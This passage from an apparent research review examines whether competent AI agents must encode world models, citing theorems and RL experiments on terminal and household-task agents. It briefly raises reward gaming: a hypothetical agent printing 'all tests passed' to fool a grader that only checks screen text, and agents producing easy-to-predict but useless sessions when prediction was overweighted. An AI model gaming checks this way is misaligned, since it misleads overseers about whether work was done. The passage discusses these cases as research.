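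*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, from June 2026, studies agents that must work in several environments without being told which one they are in. For example, two Linux machines might show the same prompt but need different commands to install a program. The paper proves that if a near-optimal agent reaches such a point and the right action depends on the environment, its memory must differ between the environments too. Suppose the right command raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, and the agent always reaches this point and is within 5 points of optimal. If we ignore discounting, someone who saw only the agent's memory could identify the machine with at least 90% accuracy. The agent can forget differences between environments that never change the best action.

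This is much less than a world model. One bit is enough to choose the right command, but it does not contain the probability that the installation will succeed. The paper recovers the transition probabilities only by also assuming that the memory is good enough to predict the value of special goals, each of which tests one possible result of an action.

What the agent must know also depends on what the grader checks, so Cifuentes's caveat about goals stated in terms of observations matters in practice. Shrivastava and colleagues graded their agents by running tests on the machine at the end of each task, so success depended on the machine's real state. If a grader checked only whether the words "all tests passed" appeared on the screen, the agent could print them without knowing whether its program worked.

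### Competence at some actions but not others

Real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of the theorem for them. It covers only afforded actions, which reliably do what the agent intends, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. On a random task of depth $d$, the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible by more than $\zeta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Its policy then encodes a partial world model, which covers the afforded actions and no others. The error has a characteristic size of

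$$\phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{d(1-\zeta)}},$$

and the chance that it exceeds this by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $\rho^{d\epsilon}/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho = 2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$. With $d = 100$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the characteristic error is 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is less than 3%.

The theorem allows for complete failure on some tasks, which makes it more realistic than a worst-case guarantee. But it assumes that failure on one task does not make failure on another more likely. The robot that wrongly believed its door opened half the time violates this assumption, because its three mistakes were at neighbouring thresholds and had the same cause. The assumption mostly excludes systematic false beliefs in advance, although these are the errors one would most want the theorem to rule out.

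Khetarpal and colleagues also used a pretrained language model to plan block-moving tasks for a simulated robot. With every action available, the model found no successful plan for three blocks within four simulations. When limited to actions it had classified as possible, it needed 2.75 simulations on average. This result supports using partial models in planning, but it does not test the theorem, because the researchers did not extract a world model from a competent agent.

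### Reinforcement learning on prediction

The theorems set a minimum for what a competent agent knows. They do not show that training an agent to succeed adds to its knowledge, or that better knowledge causes its improvement.

Developers can also reward prediction directly. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), a model predicted how an environment would respond to an agent's latest action, given the history of the interaction. The environments included terminals, search engines, phones and web browsers. In one experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a 35B model to make these predictions, scoring them with both graded criteria and fixed rules. During this training, the model used no tools and made only one prediction at a time.

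The model then improved on all seven agent benchmarks without further training. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 53.6% to 64.9% on Claw-Eval, which tests a type of agent environment absent from the training. In Terminal-Bench turns where the model's reasoning explicitly predicted the environment's response, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

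In one task, a mail server kept rejecting an address. Before training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, and so kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After training, the model correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, and added the address to the list of recipients.

The team concludes that the gains come from better prediction before acting. The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. They cover only turns where a model wrote a prediction, and the two versions may have written predictions on turns of different difficulty. Training can also change a model's other behavior while it learns to predict.

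Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, separated these effects in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy learned to predict the true next observation. Another received the same training with observations taken from other situations, so it learned wrong predictions. A third did the prediction task but received rewards at random. These are the results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, when the prompt listed the allowed actions:

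| Training | Success per attempt | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 45.8% |
| True observations | 37.3% | 57.0% |
| Wrong observations | 34.6% | 27.3% |
| Random rewards | 30.4% | 52.8% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on learning how the environment works. Without a list of allowed actions, the copy trained on true observations succeeded less often (9.0%) than the other two (14.5% and 14.3%). All three kinds of training made the model repeat itself less and produce far fewer actions that failed to execute.

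Che and colleagues did not test the Qwen Team's model, which is much larger and may have had fewer bad habits to correct. But the Qwen experiment had no comparison with wrong observations, so it does not show how much of the model's gain came from better prediction. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), a small model that wrote both a plan and a prediction solved 36.3% of puzzles in the game Sokoban, compared with 25.6% for one that wrote only a plan. This suggests that prediction helps but, like the Qwen experiment, does not show that the predictions had to be right.

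An agent that predicts so badly and acts so well need not contradict the theorems. Its success rate was still only about a third, and written predictions, like written confidence, can be a poor guide to what a model acts on. Che and colleagues compared the copies at 710 fixed decision points. The copy trained on true observations favoured true observations over wrong ones far more strongly than the copy trained on wrong observations did, yet after reasoning the two chose similar actions. In one case, the copy trained on wrong observations wrote that the microwave would not heat an apple, tried it anyway and completed the task.

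### Reinforcement learning on task success alone

Shrivastava and colleagues made the most relevant measurement of what ordinary reinforcement learning preserves. They trained terminal agents by GRPO with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed, no reward for prediction and no KL anchor. Before and after training, they measured the agents' cross-entropy loss on terminal output in 2,168 sessions recorded from a stronger model. The agents had not produced these sessions, so they could not do well just by acting in ways that made the output predictable.

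Success on held-out tasks rose from 34.2% to 54.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 35.3% to 60.3% for Qwen3-14B, while their cross-entropy loss on terminal output barely changed. Cross-entropy is a proper score, so it would normally have risen if the models had become badly overconfident about what the terminal would show. Reinforcement learning on task success seems to have left their knowledge of how the terminal responds about as good as before.

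The agents became more competent without becoming better predictors, which doesn't conflict with the theorems. They may have started with enough knowledge of terminals and learned to use it, or they may have picked up better working habits. But the Qwen3 models had probably already been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show what the earlier stages did. It also did not test whether the agents' confidence in their own answers changed.

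When Shrivastava and colleagues added a loss for predicting terminal output, the 8B model's cross-entropy on held-out tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 75% to 93%. Training with the added loss produced 23 successes in 445 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 12 for training on success alone. Continued training on prediction without any reward raised success on three sets of tasks by 4 to 10 percentage points but lowered it by 4 points on a fourth.

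When prediction was given four times the chosen weight, some agents began producing sessions whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. An agent can reduce its prediction error by learning about the world or by acting in ways that make the world easier to predict, and only a separate measure of task success can distinguish the two.

### Which combinations the theorems allow

The theorems leave room for a model that is badly calibrated in one sense and still knows how its environment behaves:

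| What the agent has lost | Can it still be competent at long goals? |
|---|---|
| Calibrated token probabilities for its answers | Yes, if its choices still change when the odds change |
| The ability to predict web pages or news | Yes, if its goals don't depend on such text |
| Accurate written predictions or percentages | Yes, if its choices don't rely on them |
| A distinction that no goal tests | Yes, until a new goal requires it |
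| The probability of a rare event | Yes, unless its goals are long enough for the event to matter |
| Probabilities that decide between its options on many goals | No |

The first and last rows can describe the same probability. A coding agent might give 99% to every token of a repair that has a 60% chance of working. If it still tests that repair before submitting, but skips the tests for a repair with a 90% chance, only its token probabilities are overconfident. If it skips the tests for both repairs, its decisions are overconfident too, and it will fail more often on tasks where checking is worthwhile. An agent with low enough regret on a rich set of such tasks cannot be making overconfident decisions of this kind.

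Good calibration does not imply competence either. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can predict its environment well and still fail because it plans badly.

Researchers could find out which combination reinforcement learning produces by testing one model before and after training on task success. They would measure the calibration of its answers, its loss on the environment's responses, and whether it switches between submitting and checking at the right odds. No published study appears to have made all three measurements on the same model.
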